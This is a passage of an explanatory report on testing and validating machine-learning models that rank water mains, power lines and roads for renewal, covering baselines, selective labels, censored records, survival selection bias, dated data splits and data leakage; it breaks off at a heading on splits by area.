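# Machine-learning models in public infrastructure decisions: testing, monitoring and accountability

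## What predictive models decide about public infrastructure

Public bodies and regulated utilities maintain water mains, power lines, roads, bridges and many other things that wear out. Each item that a crew can inspect, repair or replace is an asset. A large owner has thousands of assets and can afford to renew only a small share of them each year. A predictive model is a program that uses past records to estimate something the owner doesn't know about each asset, such as the chance that a pipe will break next year. A planning model is a predictive model whose estimates help the owner choose or rank long-term spending, rather than make decisions within hours or days.

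*Water Main Break Rates in the USA and Canada* (Barfuss, 2023), a survey of 802 utilities, estimates that about 260,000 water mains break each year in the two countries, at a cost of about $2.6 billion in maintenance and repair. The utilities estimated that, on average, 19.4% of their mains were past their useful life and that they lacked the money to replace them. Most aim to replace about 1% of their network a year, so a pipe may not be replaced for a century.

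Age is the obvious guide for choosing the 1%, but other factors matter too. In Barfuss's survey, cast iron pipes had about ten times as many breaks per mile as PVC pipes, and ductile iron pipes had about six times as many in highly corrosive soil as in mild soil. (A PVC trade association paid part of the survey's cost, so the first comparison warrants some care.) A model can weigh many such factors at once.

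### Five kinds of prediction

The most familiar predictive models estimate which assets will fail. Vishwakarma (2025), in *Risk-based Renewal Prioritization Models (RPM) for Potable Water Pipeline Infrastructure Systems*, built one model to score pipe segments from 0 to 5 for likelihood of failure and another to score the consequences on the same scale. A third program then listed renewals that fit the budget.

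Other models estimate existing conditions that are hidden from view. Many towns do not know which of their service lines, the small pipes between the water main and a house, contain lead. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) describes models that estimate the chance of lead from the age of the home, tax data and earlier test results. A town can then dig where the chance is high and rely on a visual check where it is low. Flint, Michigan, used a model to search for lead pipes.

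Deterioration models forecast gradual decline. Egge, Tate and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Role and Use Within State DOTs*, describe an Iowa comparison of the transport department's regression formulas for pavement with a deep-learning model, a many-layered program that finds its own patterns in data. The deep-learning model predicted pavement condition more accurately and with less bias. The regression formulas took more labour, but engineers could see how they produced their results.

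A hazard model predicts risk from an asset's surroundings. SA Power Networks, a South Australian electricity company, wants to know where lightning or trees are likely to cause faults so that it can direct inspection, trimming and stronger equipment there. *Scalable Geospatial Machine Learning for Power-Line Asset Risk* (Sokolovsky, Merai and colleagues, 2026), written by the company's staff, combines five years of fault records with terrain, satellite measures of vegetation, lightning history and distance to water and buildings. California's electricity companies use wildfire-risk models to make similar choices.

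Demand models estimate how heavily people use an asset. Louisiana's transport department is switching from older methods to machine learning to estimate traffic volume, according to the National Academies' *Implementing Machine Learning at State Departments of Transportation* (2024), a guide for state agencies. Traffic affects how fast a road wears and how many people a closure delays.

Few of these programs resemble a chatbot. Sokolovsky and colleagues, for example, used 700 rounds of small decision trees, each a chain of at most four questions about an asset and its surroundings. The model combines the answers into a probability.

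### From a record to a trench

A hypothetical water utility has 20,000 pipe segments and enough money to renew 400 of them a year. About 200 segments break each year, once each. If its pipes broke at the average rate in Barfuss's survey, 11.1 breaks per 100 miles a year, the network would be about 1,800 miles long and the average segment about 475 feet. At Barfuss's illustrative price of $1 million a mile, renewing 400 segments would cost about $36 million a year.

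If the utility picked its 400 segments at random, 2% of the network, it would on average catch 4 of the 200 segments about to break (0.02 × 200) and miss about 196. The number caught would fall between one and eight in nearly every year. Any selection method has to catch more than four on average, and a model also has to do better than simple rules such as replacing the oldest pipes first.

Now follow one segment, a cast-iron main from 1958, through the process.

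**Records.** The database holds the main's age, material, diameter, soil and past breaks. Typical errors are wrong dates, breaks logged against the neighboring segment, and repairs that nobody recorded. In the Iowa comparison, unrecorded maintenance was a weakness of the deep-learning model. If a crew resurfaces a road and leaves no record, the data show worn pavement improving with no apparent cause.

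The model compares the main with thousands of other segments and searches for combinations of features associated with breaks. It can find the wrong pattern. If crews in one district log every break and crews in another log only half, pipes in the first district will look worse than they are compared with pipes in the second.

A model's score for a pipe segment might be a 5% chance of a break next year. That figure can be too high or too low even if the model ranks the segments correctly. Converting a probability from one time span to another also adds assumptions. Sokolovsky and colleagues converted a probability P over H years into a yearly one with the formula 1 − (1 − P)^(1/H), which turns 10% over five years into about 2.1% a year. The formula assumes that the risk stays the same each year, which is more plausible for lightning than for a corroding pipe.

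The utility ranks its segments by score and sets a cutoff after the 400th. Ranking by likelihood of failure alone may place a main that serves six houses above a slightly sounder one that feeds a hospital, which is why Vishwakarma also scored consequences.

An engineer reviews the model's list of mains to renew and changes it. She may know that a gas company will open the same street next spring, so renewing the main then would be cheap. She may also reject a good prediction out of habit, or accept a bad one because she has no time to check it. According to the AASHTO Journal's *AASHTO Survey Reviews Impact of AI on Operations*, an official of the Texas transport department told a conference panel that humans must make the final decisions when the department uses AI. This requirement helps prevent such mistakes only if those humans have the time and information to disagree with the model.

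**Budget and construction.** Planners group segments into projects, estimate costs and hire contractors. Cost estimates can be badly wrong. Egge and colleagues report that a new model for Wisconsin cut the average percentage error of project cost estimates by 30% compared with the state's earlier tables; their consulting firm worked on the model. Grouping also changes which segments the utility renews, because once a contractor has closed a street, it makes sense to renew the low-ranking segments on either side too. The ranking may be several years old by the time construction starts.

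Crews should add what they find in the trench to the records. The EPA describes lead pipe work as a loop in which inspections update the inventory and the updated inventory informs the next round of predictions.

### Training, testing and assurance

During training, a model adjusts its internal settings until its outputs match known outcomes, which for the invented utility would be past breaks. A close match is little evidence that the model can predict future breaks, because a flexible enough model can memorise the past ones. Developers therefore test the model on held-out data, which are records they use only for testing and not to build or tune it.

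Sokolovsky and colleagues used a common testing method. They split the records into five parts, trained on four, predicted the fifth, and repeated this until they had predicted every part. They acknowledge that they did not separate the parts by date or area, so a pole in the test data could stand beside one in the training data, and that their results may therefore be optimistic for new regions or future years.

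The EPA uses "validation" for a phase in which developers are still adjusting the model, before a final test on new data, while the National Academies' guide uses the word for the test on unseen data itself. A buyer who hears that a model has passed validation should ask which meaning the seller intends.

Even a properly run test shows how a model performs only under the conditions its data came from. Distribution shift is a difference between those conditions and the ones in which an agency uses the model. It may exist from the first day, as when a town adopts a lead-pipe model from a town with much older houses. Shift that develops during use is called drift. For example, between Utah State University's surveys of 2018 and 2023, the share of water mains made of cast iron or asbestos cement fell from 41.1% to 33.3%, and the overall break rate fell from 14.0 to 11.1 per 100 miles a year.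 Barfuss told Landers (2024) that the decline in breaks might simply reflect the disappearance of those two materials. The later survey was also much larger, so part of the change may come from who responded. A model trained on the older network would need retesting on the newer one.

Assurance is the evidence, review and continuing checks that justify relying on a model for a stated use. The use must be stated because a model may be good enough for choosing where to send an inspector, when a mistake wastes a morning, but not for choosing which mile of pipe to dig up.

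### Why infrastructure is a hard case

Failures are rare. In the invented utility, a segment has a 1% chance of breaking in a given year, so a program that predicted "no break" for every segment would be right 99% of the time but useless. A model would also have few breaks to learn from. Five years of records would contain about 1,000, and at least 95% of the segments would have none.

Records also cover only part of an asset's life. Utilities in Barfuss's survey expected a main to last 78 years on average, and the mains that failed were on average 53 years old. A utility whose computerised break log starts in 2005 has only about twenty years of data on each pipe. It knows little about how its plastic pipes will behave at 80, because hardly any have reached that age.

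The results of a decision take years to appear, and some never do. Suppose the utility listed 400 pipe segments, left them in the ground for a year and counted the breaks. A random list would average four breaks, and a list twice as good would average eight. But a random list would have eight or more in about one year out of twenty, so one year's count is weak evidence of whether a list is modestly better than chance. Normally the utility would replace the segments at once, and nobody would find out whether the old pipes were about to break.

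A utility that replaces a mile of sound main on a model's recommendation spends about $1 million and cannot move the new pipe to the street that needed it. If the model has a systematic fault, the utility may complete several annual replacement programmes before the fault shows up in its records of pipe breaks.

### How widely agencies use such models

AI use in general is common among US transport departments. In the survey behind the National Academies' guide, respondents from 15 of 29 states said that their agency had machine learning in use or in development. That count includes many uses other than planning, such as traffic-incident detection. The National Academies' *AI Applications for Automatic Pavement Condition Evaluation* (2024) lists 38 of 43 responding departments as running automated surveys of pavement distress. These surveys measure existing cracks but do not forecast a road's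 future condition.

Using predictions to guide spending is much less common. Egge and colleagues catalogued more than 60 uses of AI at transport agencies, many of them programs that recognise objects in images. Nebraska, for example, obtained a statewide guardrail inventory in ten weeks for about $60,000. Egge and colleagues found no state that had openly and widely adopted AI to model deterioration or recommend treatments, although several had taken part in research. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Transportation*, also judged that public agencies were at an early stage of adoption, although the professionals they surveyed saw asset management as one of the areas most ready for AI. Concerns about data may partly explain the limited adoption. In the AASHTO survey of transport officials, 76% named data quality and availability as a main challenge or risk of AI,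 and 61.3% named reliability.

Less data is available on water utilities. Under a quarter of the utilities that answered Barfuss's detailed questionnaire in 2022 used machine learning to assess the condition of their assets. WaterWorld's *The State of Asset Management in Water & Wastewater* (2026), a trade-press survey of 100 professionals, describes AI adoption as almost nonexistent. The two surveys used different samples and questions, so their results do not show a decline, but both suggest that most utilities still choose pipes by other means. In an industry survey by the American Water Works Association (AWWA), 49% of respondents said they had no policy governing AI use.

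Some utilities without such a model may be losing little. Sugar Land, Texas, tested whether machine learning could improve its pipe priorities using data that most utilities already hold, such as work orders, a basic inventory and consequence ratings. In *Probing Hype Between Pipes*, Poudel and Surface (2026) write that the city's experience suggests traditional risk scores remain reliable under those limits, though better data may change the answer. Vishwakarma reports the opposite from several US utilities, where the new models beat age-based rules and rules of thumb in tests on past data. The developer ran those tests, and Vishwakarma's review of the field found that real-world validation of renewal methods is limited and often done in-house.

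## What to settle before testing: the decision, the target and the records

Sugar Land tested its pipe model to improve its existing priorities. Any agency that tests a model should state in writing what the test is for.

Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that this work should begin before anyone looks at the data. They warn against finding an outcome in the organisation's database that a model can predict accurately and then looking for a use for the model. They write about decisions affecting people, such as bail and housing, but a utility with decades of work orders can make the same mistake.

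The National Academies' guide has an agency make two decisions before any pilot project, either of which can end the effort. The agency first decides whether machine learning suits one of its needs. It then checks its data, staff and funding, makes a case to its leaders, and decides whether and how to plan a pilot.

### A statement of intended use

A statement of intended use sets out the decision that a model will guide, who makes it, over what period and with what budget. It also names the baseline rule, which is the simpler method the model must beat, and the test result that would make the agency drop the model. The invented water utility might write this one:

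| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Decision | Which 400 of the 20,000 pipe segments to renew next year |
| Who decides | The head of asset planning approves the list. Engineers may swap segments but must record their reasons. |
| Timing | Staff fix the list each December, using only records that exist by then. |
| Budget | About $36 million a year |
| Treatment | Full replacement with new pipe |
| Target | A reported break on the segment in the next calendar year |
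| Baseline rules | Oldest first, which is current practice; and most breaks in the past ten years first, with ties going to the older segment |
| Grounds for rejection | In tests on five past years, the model's lists catch fewer than ten more breaks a year, on average, than the better baseline rule. |
| Uses not covered | Emergency repairs; setting the total renewal budget |

The margin of ten breaks is a rough estimate that assumes the utility expects to spend about $100,000 a year on the model's data, software and staff. Barfuss's totals imply that an average break costs about $10,000 in maintenance and repair, so ten breaks cost about the same amount. If the utility sets the margin after seeing the results, people who have worked on the model for a year will be tempted to call three extra breaks a success.

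An agency should also ask what else the money could buy. For the invented utility, $100,000 would renew about one more segment, so a model that works is a better use of the money. But Liu and colleagues describe research on German unemployment services that found that, when resources are very scarce, adding more usually does more good than targeting them better.

The target needs as much care as the margin. The utility wants decades of reliable water, but the model predicts one year of reported breaks. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) call such a gap a target-construct mismatch, where the target is the variable a model predicts and the construct is what people care about. One of their examples is a health-care model that predicts patients' future costs as a proxy for their medical needs. They point out that costs are a poor guide to need where some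 people have less access to care. Similarly, a pipe model that predicts reported breaks leaves out slow leaks that never reach the surface.

### Choosing the baseline rule

A baseline should resemble what the agency would do without the model. Liu and colleagues borrow the term "bureaucratic counterfactual" for this. Many utilities start with a rule that engineers then adjust, so a fair comparison may include the lists that engineers drew up in past years.

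A model looks better when it is compared with a weak baseline, and an oldest-first rule may be one. Hammond and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptual Water Main Failure Risk*, studied records from the East Bay Municipal Utility District, which supplies water to 1.4 million customers in California. They found that the break rate of the district's cast-iron mains rose until the mains were about 70 years old and then fell substantially. Gaps in the records may explain some of the fall. If the fall is real, an oldest-first rule would send crews to some of the district's more durable pipes, and a mediocre model could beat the rule.

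A rule based on past breaks is probably harder for a model to outperform. About 5% of the roughly 200,000 segments that Hammond and colleagues modelled broke at least once between 1997 and 2020, and more than a third of those broke again in the same period.

Simple rules often predict outcomes for people nearly as well as complex models do. Wang and colleagues cite a study of COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. A formula with two inputs was almost as accurate as COMPAS, which had access to 137. Liu and colleagues cite a study of Wisconsin schools, in which information about the school and district identified pupils for dropout programmes as effectively as individual risk scores did. Pipe breaks may be different, since their physical causes are more regular, but a utility can check at little cost whether a simple rule does nearly as well.

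Simple rules are also easier to explain. Wang and colleagues favour the broad priority groups that the United States used for early COVID-19 vaccines, partly because the public could debate them. Residents can check a rule such as "three breaks in ten years" against what they have seen in their own street, which they cannot do with hundreds of decision trees. If a model and a simple rule perform about equally well, the utility should keep the rule.

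### Why the riskiest pipe may not be the best one to replace

Most pipe models estimate the chance that a pipe will break if the utility leaves it alone. The benefit of replacing it depends on two more quantities: the chance that the new pipe will break, and the harm a break would do. For one year,

benefit = (p₀ − p₁) × C

where p₀ is the chance of a break if the old pipe stays, p₁ is the chance after replacement, and C is the cost of the harm from one break. Suppose the invented utility has three candidates, each of which would cost $90,000 to replace:

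| Segment | Chance of a break if left | Chance if replaced | Harm per break | Harm avoided per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hillside main | 10% | 7% | $20,000 | $600 |
| Street main | 6% | 0.5% | $20,000 | $1,100 |
| Hospital main | 4% | 0.5% | $200,000 | $7,000 |

The hillside main is the most likely to break, but it is the worst candidate for replacement because the slipping ground would damage a new pipe almost as much. At these rates, replacing it would take 150 years to pay for itself, against about 13 years for the hospital main. Both times would really be shorter, because old pipes tend to get worse. A valve to lower the water pressure might suit the hillside better. If it cost $10,000 and cut the chance of a break from 10% to 6%, it would avoid $800 of harm a year, more than a new pipe would, at a ninth of the price.

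Liu and colleagues describe the same choice in general terms. Let Y(0) be the harm without treatment, Y(1) the harm with it, and X what the agency knows about a case. The agency can treat the cases with the highest expected harm without treatment, E[Y(0) | X], or those with the largest expected reduction in harm, E[Y(0) − Y(1) | X]. These policies can pick very different cases. In a US programme they discuss, officials required unemployed people to attend job services and training if a model predicted a long time on benefits. The predicted time turned out to be largely unrelated to how much the programme helped.

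Ranking by risk works well when treatment reduces risk by a similar proportion everywhere. Pipe replacement often comes close to this because new pipes rarely break. If p₁ is near zero for every segment and replacement costs are similar, the utility can rank by p₀ × C without estimating the benefit separately. This is less safe for relining a pipe, lowering its pressure or trimming trees near a power line, because the effect may vary greatly from place to place.

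Estimating a varying effect is difficult because nobody can observe the same pipe both treated and untreated in the same year. Analysts have to compare similar pipes instead, and Liu and colleagues list what this requires. Each kind of pipe must include both treated and untreated examples. A utility that replaces every main after its third break has no unreplaced mains with three breaks to compare. The treated and untreated pipes must also not differ in any unrecorded way that affects breaks. This condition fails if engineers chose which pipes to treat by the look of the metal and did not record what they saw.

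Analysts also cannot tell from a model's inner workings which inputs cause the outcome it predicts. Hammond and colleagues found that heavier traffic went with fewer breaks in cast-iron mains, but this does not mean that adding traffic would protect them. Yasuno (2026) notes in *Understanding Deterioration Random Effects for Causal Discovery in Infrastructure Management* that the usual scores for how much each input matters do not separate causes from inputs that are only correlated with the outcome.

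### When a prediction is enough

Some decisions need no estimate of cause and effect. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, compare two people who are thinking about rain. One sees clouds and wonders whether to take an umbrella. The other faces a drought and wonders whether to pay for a rain dance. The first needs only a forecast, while the second needs to know whether rain dances cause rain. The general formula is

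dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X₀)

where π is the payoff, X₀ the action and Y the outcome. The term ∂π/∂X₀ is the direct value of the action, which depends on Y and so calls for a prediction. The rest is the value that comes from changing Y, which calls for causal evidence. An umbrella does not affect the rain, so ∂Y/∂X₀ is zero and a prediction is enough.

Digging to look for a lead pipe is an umbrella problem, because digging does not change what the pipe is made of. Kleinberg and colleagues give the targeting of health inspections as another example. Replacing a water main is different because it is meant to prevent breaks. Predicting which mains will break can be nearly enough for that decision, but only because engineers already know most of the causal part, namely that new pipes seldom break.

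The main example in Kleinberg and colleagues' paper is hip and knee replacement. The operation is painful and recovery takes months, so it does little for a patient who dies soon afterwards. They trained a model on the records of about 65,000 patients in Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, and tested it on about 33,000 others. Between one and twelve months after surgery, 4.2% of all patients died, compared with 24.2% of the 10% with the highest predicted risk. Kleinberg and colleagues calculated that giving those high-risk patients' operations to other eligible patients would avert 10,512 futile operations a year, but would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived.

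Wang and colleagues object that the model predicts who will die, not who will benefit from the operation. Patients recover at different speeds and value the operation differently, and nearly four patients would wait for each futile operation averted. Kleinberg and colleagues partly anticipated this objection by checking signs of likely benefit, such as visits to a doctor for joint pain. They found no significant variation with predicted risk, but this evidence is indirect. Wang and colleagues also write that they have found no real problem in which the best intervention can be chosen without causal modelling. This seems too strong for infrastructure, where inspections are a clear counterexample, but it is a fair warning about repairs whose effects nobody has measured.

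Wang and colleagues make seven objections to what they call predictive optimization, the use of machine learning to predict a person's future and make decisions about that person. Models of pipes fall outside this definition, as do models that choose areas for police patrols, but they add that systems outside the definition are not necessarily legitimate.

Three of the objections apply to pipes with little change: good predictions may not lead to good decisions, the target may differ from the goal, and the training data may not match the conditions of use. The objection that models perform unequally across groups needs restating, because fairness is owed to the people who drink the water, not to the pipes. If crews log a smaller share of the breaks in one district, using the model may lead to less spending on its residents.

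Wang and colleagues also object that people need explanations and appeals to contest a model's decisions effectively, and that providing these reduces the savings from automation. When the decisions are about pipes, residents of a neighbourhood that keeps losing its water may still want to contest them, but hearing their complaint costs far less than handling an appeal from every defendant or loan applicant.

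The other two objections are weaker for pipes. Wang and colleagues argue that social outcomes are hard to predict, but they contrast these with relatively deterministic physical systems. They also warn that people change their behaviour to get a better score. Pipes can't react to a score, but a district manager who wants new mains could start logging every minor leak as a break.

They conclude that developers and the officials who use a model should have to justify it, so that critics do not have to prove harm. The same burden of proof suits public works. A written ground for rejection puts it in place, because the utility keeps its old rule unless testing justifies replacing it.

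### Failures that nobody sees

A model's training records may leave out much of what happened. One common fault is selective labels, where the agency knows the outcome only for assets that someone chose to inspect or that failed visibly. Lenders have the same problem. Wang and colleagues note that the loan company Upstart has repayment data only on people who received loans.

A burst main that floods a street gets reported quickly, but a small leak may run unnoticed for a long time, so the reported dates of severe breaks are probably closer to the true ones. Hammond and colleagues therefore modelled only the two most severe of the East Bay district's five grades of break, which made up 91% of the total. As a result, their findings may not hold for small leaks.

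Inspection records can also mislead because engineers choose which segments to inspect. Suppose engineers at the invented utility inspect 500 segments they already distrust and find 100 badly corroded. If the developer treats the other 19,500 segments as sound, the model will learn to reproduce the engineers' suspicions. If the developer trains only on the 500, the model will predict corrosion in about one segment in five, which is probably far too many for the whole network. Inspecting some segments at random would help correct both errors.

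Special care can also make a dangerous asset look safe. Wang and colleagues describe a hospital model that predicted a lower risk of readmission for patients with asthma, because doctors were more likely to send those patients to intensive care and the better care lowered their risk. Similarly, a water main beside a hospital may have few breaks because the utility keeps its pressure steady. A model without data on the pressure control may rank the main as safe, and the utility may then cut back the control that prevented the breaks.

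### Histories that start late and stop early

Censoring means that records start too late or stop too early to show when an asset failed or would have failed. Crews laid pipes in the East Bay district as early as 1866, but its digital break records begin in 1997. Hammond and colleagues had records for about 23 of the 155 years in which mains could have broken, or 15%.

The invented utility has a cast-iron main from 1958. If the break log starts in 2005 and shows no break by 2025, the utility knows that the main had no recorded break between the ages of 47 and 67. It does not know what happened earlier or what will happen next. Recording the main as never having broken would be wrong. Dropping it for lack of a failure date would also be wrong, because a dataset of only failed pipes makes pipes look short-lived. The average age of failed mains in Barfuss's survey has this flaw because it leaves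 out every main still working.

Survival analysis is a family of statistical methods for incomplete histories like these. It counts each pipe only at the ages when someone was keeping records, so the 1958 main counts only from age 47 to 67. If the log covers 500 pipes at age 60 and five of them break at that age, the hazard, or yearly chance of failure among pipes that have lasted that long, is 1%.

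The resulting ageing curves differ between networks. In the Australian Water Association's *Survival Analysis of Water Pipelines*, the hazard rises from 0.03% a year at age 65 to 0.55% at age 134, while the East Bay cast-iron mains appeared to become safer after about age 70. A utility that uses another's curve could be wrong even about whether the hazard rises or falls with age.

Ordinary machine-learning methods have no built-in way to use data from a pipe whose failure date is unknown. *Improving Urban Water Security through Pipe-Break Prediction Models* (Snider and McBean, 2020) compares decision trees with a survival model for predicting when a cast-iron pipe will next break. Several research groups have found that machine learning is better at identifying pipes that will break soon, while survival analysis is better at forecasting long-term trends.

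Combining survival analysis with machine learning may work better than using either alone. *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning and Survival Analysis Combinations* (2023) tested five methods on data from four utilities, with most failure times unknown. The methods that built survival analysis into machine learning predicted breaks more accurately than a standard survival model or a pure machine-learning model. A random survival forest, which averages many decision trees that each estimate survival over time, did consistently well. A company helped fund the study and develop the models. The data and code are confidential, so outsiders cannot repeat the comparison. Four utilities are also too few to settle which method another utility should use.

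### Pipes missing from the register

Many utilities delete a pipe from the asset register when they replace it. This can reverse the apparent effect of age. Suppose the invented utility follows 1,000 old segments and 1,000 middle-aged ones for ten years. It tends to replace old segments that break and to repair the younger ones:

| | Old segments | Middle-aged segments |
|---|---|---|
| In the ground at the start | 1,000 | 1,000 |
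| Broke at least once in ten years | 300 (30%) | 150 (15%) |
| Replaced after a break and deleted | 240 | 10 |
| Still in the register | 760 | 990 |
| Still in the register, with a break | 60 (7.9%) | 140 (14.1%) |

The old segments were twice as likely to break, but in the register that remains they look only about half as likely. A model trained on that register would rate old pipes as safe, and the utility would move its money to younger ones. Tests on the same register would not reveal the mistake, because the test data would lack the same pipes.

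Scheidegger, Scholten and colleagues call this "survival selection bias" in *Extension of pipe failure models to consider the absence of data from replaced pipes* (2013). They propose a correction that combines a model of how pipes break with a model of how the utility replaces them, to account for pipes that are probably missing from the data. The correction depends on a good description of past replacement decisions, which a utility may not have. It is simpler to keep each retired pipe in the register with the date and reason for its removal.

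The East Bay district had kept records of many of its retired pipes. Hammond and colleagues filled some of the gaps by finding breaks that matched no pipe in the register and adding a pipe with the features the repair crew had noted. This method cannot identify pipes removed before 1997, or pipes that the district removed later without a break and did not keep on file.

These gaps are one possible reason the district's oldest cast-iron mains look so sturdy. Another is that foundries cast pipes in sand pits before 1920, which left the walls uneven, and the thicker pipes may be the ones still in use. Mild local conditions may also have helped. Hammond and colleagues could not tell how much each explanation contributes, so the district's data do not show that a 100-year-old main is safer than a 70-year-old one of the same make.

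### Misplaced breaks and repeated breaks

A break record is useful only if it is linked to the right pipe. The East Bay district knew where its mains lay to within about a foot, but it filed each break under the nearest street address, with no direct link to a pipe. Hammond and colleagues wrote a program that moved each break from the address to the main, using the small pipes that connect the two. The program then compared the crew's notes with details of nearby mains, such as material and year of installation, and assigned the break to the most likely one. If the crew guessed the material wrongly, the program could assign the break to the wrong main.

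Such errors matter because breaks are rare. If the invented utility assigned 10% of its 200 yearly breaks to a neighbouring segment, 20 sound segments a year would be recorded as broken and 20 broken ones would be missed. Where an iron main and a plastic main share a street, these errors would also make plastic look worse and iron look better.

Even a correctly placed break raises a further question, because a pipe that has just broken is more likely to break again. In the East Bay records the extra risk lasted roughly 5 to 15 years, depending on the material. For cast iron, it seemed to grow with each further break. One explanation is self-excitation, in which a break or its repair disturbs the pipe and helps to cause the next break. Hammond and colleagues represented it with a formula that seismologists also use for earthquakes and their aftershocks:

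break rate = μ + Σ α e^(−γ(t − tₖ))

Here μ is the pipe's background rate, which depends on features such as its diameter and soil. Each past break, at time tₖ, adds α to the rate, and this increase fades at a speed set by γ. If α were 5 percentage points a year and γ were 0.2, a break would add 5 points at once and about 1.8 points five years later.

The formula fitted the data, but that does not prove that breaks cause more breaks. A pipe in bad soil would also break repeatedly, however well crews repaired it. The cause matters a great deal when a utility is choosing between better repair methods and new pipe, but hardly at all when it only needs a list of likely breaks.

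Hammond and colleagues compared versions of three published models with and without self-excitation, using held-out breaks from 2018 to 2020. Adding self-excitation made one model worse at identifying which pipes would break. Without it, that model did nearly as well as the best of the others and needed much less computing. It already gave different break rates to pipes with and without an earlier recorded break, which may have captured most of the useful information. But it was worse than the others at forecasting the total number of breaks across the network. A utility would therefore have reason to use one model to choose which pipes to replace and another to set its repair budget.

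## Holding out data so that the test resembles the decision

Hammond and colleagues split their records by date and tested their models on breaks from 2018 to 2020. If they had instead held out a random tenth of all the breaks since 1997, or every break in one town, the same models would have scored differently.

The held-out records should differ from the training records as an agency's future cases will differ from its past ones. A utility choosing next year's renewals has records of its own pipes only up to December. A town that buys a model from elsewhere may have no records of its own. The utility and the town need different tests, and a model can pass one test and fail the other.

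### Random splits

In a random split, the developer assigns each record to training or testing by chance, often with 80 percent going to training and 20 percent to testing. The repeated five-part split that Sokolovsky and colleagues used on their power-line records is an example of cross-validation.

Random splits work well when a model will be used to fill gaps in existing data. Suppose a town has dug up 2,000 service lines, chosen at random, and wants to predict which of the other 8,000 contain lead. The other lines lie among those already dug up, and their material does not change from year to year, so predicting a random subset of the 2,000 from the rest closely resembles the real task.

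Breaks are different because the utility has to predict the future. If the invented utility's break log covers 2005 to 2025, its 20,000 segments give 420,000 rows, one per segment per year. A random split might put the 1958 cast-iron main's rows for 2014 and 2016 in the training data and its row for 2015 in the test data. Nobody choosing pipes for 2015 would have had the 2016 row. The main's exact length, diameter and year of installation also nearly identify it, so a flexible model can memorise that this main breaks often without learning which kinds of main break often.

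The city of Kitchener, Ontario, publishes its pipe inventory and break records, and researchers have used these to build an open repository of break-prediction models. The researchers criticise several earlier pipe studies for splitting their data at random. In their own trial, models scored very well on a random split of the older records but much worse on breaks from 2018 to 2023, which the researchers had set aside. Models trained and tested by date scored more consistently but still predicted the later years unreliably.

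### Splits by date

In a dated split, the developer trains the model on records up to a cut-off and tests it on what happened afterwards. This is the natural test for an annual renewal list. A single cut-off might fall just before an unusually mild winter, so analysts move it forward a year at a time and repeat the test. The invented utility could divide its log like this:

| Stage | Training records | Years to predict | What developers may change |
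|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning | 2005–2015, adding a year each round up to 2005–2019 | 2016 to 2020, one per round | Inputs, type of model and settings |
| Freeze | None | None | Nothing. They file the code, the settings and the baseline rules. |
| Final test | 2005–2020, adding a year each round up to 2005–2024 | 2021 to 2025, one per round | Nothing, though they retrain the model on each added year |
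| Use | 2005–2025 | 2026 | Nothing without a new test |

Tuning means choosing the settings that training does not adjust, such as how many questions each decision tree may contain. Developers try many versions and keep the one that does best on 2016 to 2020. Its score for those years will be too high because it is partly due to luck. Suppose 50 versions would each catch 30 breaks a year in the long run. Over five years, chance typically moves the yearly average by about 2.4 breaks. If each version's luck were independent, the best of the 50 would appear to catch about 35 a year. The exaggeration would be smaller in practice because versions of one model pick many of the same pipes, but five breaks a year is half the margin the utility set for accepting a model.

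For this reason, the utility runs the final test only once. If the model fails and the developers revise it to do better on 2021 to 2025, those years become tuning data, and the utility must wait for new breaks before it can run another final test.

Records dated before the cut-off can still contain information that was added later. A crew may repair a main in November and the office may enter the work order in January, too late for a December list, so the utility should filter breaks by the date of entry. If a crew corrected a main's material after digging it up in 2023, today's register would include a fact that nobody knew in 2020. Predicting breaks over a longer period also requires a gap between the last training row and the cut-off. If the utility were predicting breaks over five years, a training row for 2018 would include breaks up to 2022. With a cut-off at the end of 2020, the last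 usable row would be the one for 2016.

Replaced pipes are harder to deal with because nobody knows whether the roughly 400 segments the utility renewed in 2021 would have broken that year. Under current practice they were the oldest segments, the same ones the oldest-first rule would have picked, so counting them as unbroken would make the rule look useless. The utility could instead exclude them and use each method to select 400 of the segments that stayed in the ground. This is fairer, although it judges the oldest-first rule only on the next-oldest segments.

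### Data leakage

The late work order and the corrected register are examples of data leakage, in which a model receives information during development or testing that would not be available when an agency uses it. Leakage usually makes a model look better than it is.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, gathered 20 papers that had found leakage in 17 fields, from medicine to computer security, affecting 329 papers in total. By May 2024, their running list covered 41 papers on errors in 30 fields, affecting 648 papers. These totals do not show how common leakage is, because Kapoor and Narayanan searched for papers that reported it. They consider their survey a lower bound, partly because most reviewers read the papers but not the code. The running list also lowers some of the original figures. For one review of 62 radiology papers,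 the number with errors fell from 62 to 16.

Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish eight types of leakage. Each has an equivalent in work on water mains:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| No test set | The developer reports how well the model fits the breaks it trained on. |
| Preparing training and test data together | The developer fills gaps in pressure readings with an average that includes the test years. |
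| Choosing inputs with the test data | Out of 200 possible inputs, the developer keeps the 20 that best match breaks in all years. |
| Duplicates | One main has two numbers in the register, and its copies fall on opposite sides of the split. |
| Illegitimate inputs | The inputs include "repair clamp fitted", which crews record only after a break. |
| Training on the future | The developer trains on breaks from 2023 and tests on 2021. |
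| Related records on both sides | The same main appears in training and test data in different years. |
| Unrepresentative test data | The developer drops mains of unknown material, which are the hardest to predict. |

Because breaks are rare, developers often balance the data by copying the rows that contain them. This is harmless if they split the data first and copy only the training rows. But if they make ten copies of each break and then split the data 80 to 20 at random, almost every break in the test data also appears in the training data.

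Having related records in both the training and test data is a fault only in some tests. The hypothetical utility will use its model on mains whose history it already has, so the same main can properly appear in the training data for 2019 and the test data for 2021. That split would mislead a buyer who wanted predictions for mains with no history.

Leakage can also make a complex model look better than a simpler one. Several papers on predicting civil wars reported that complex models far outperformed logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined this research and found leakage in every paper that made the claim. Once they corrected the errors, the complex models were not substantively better. They add that nobody could have found the errors by reading the papers, so a utility needs access to a developer's code and data as well as the reported scores.

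### Splits by area

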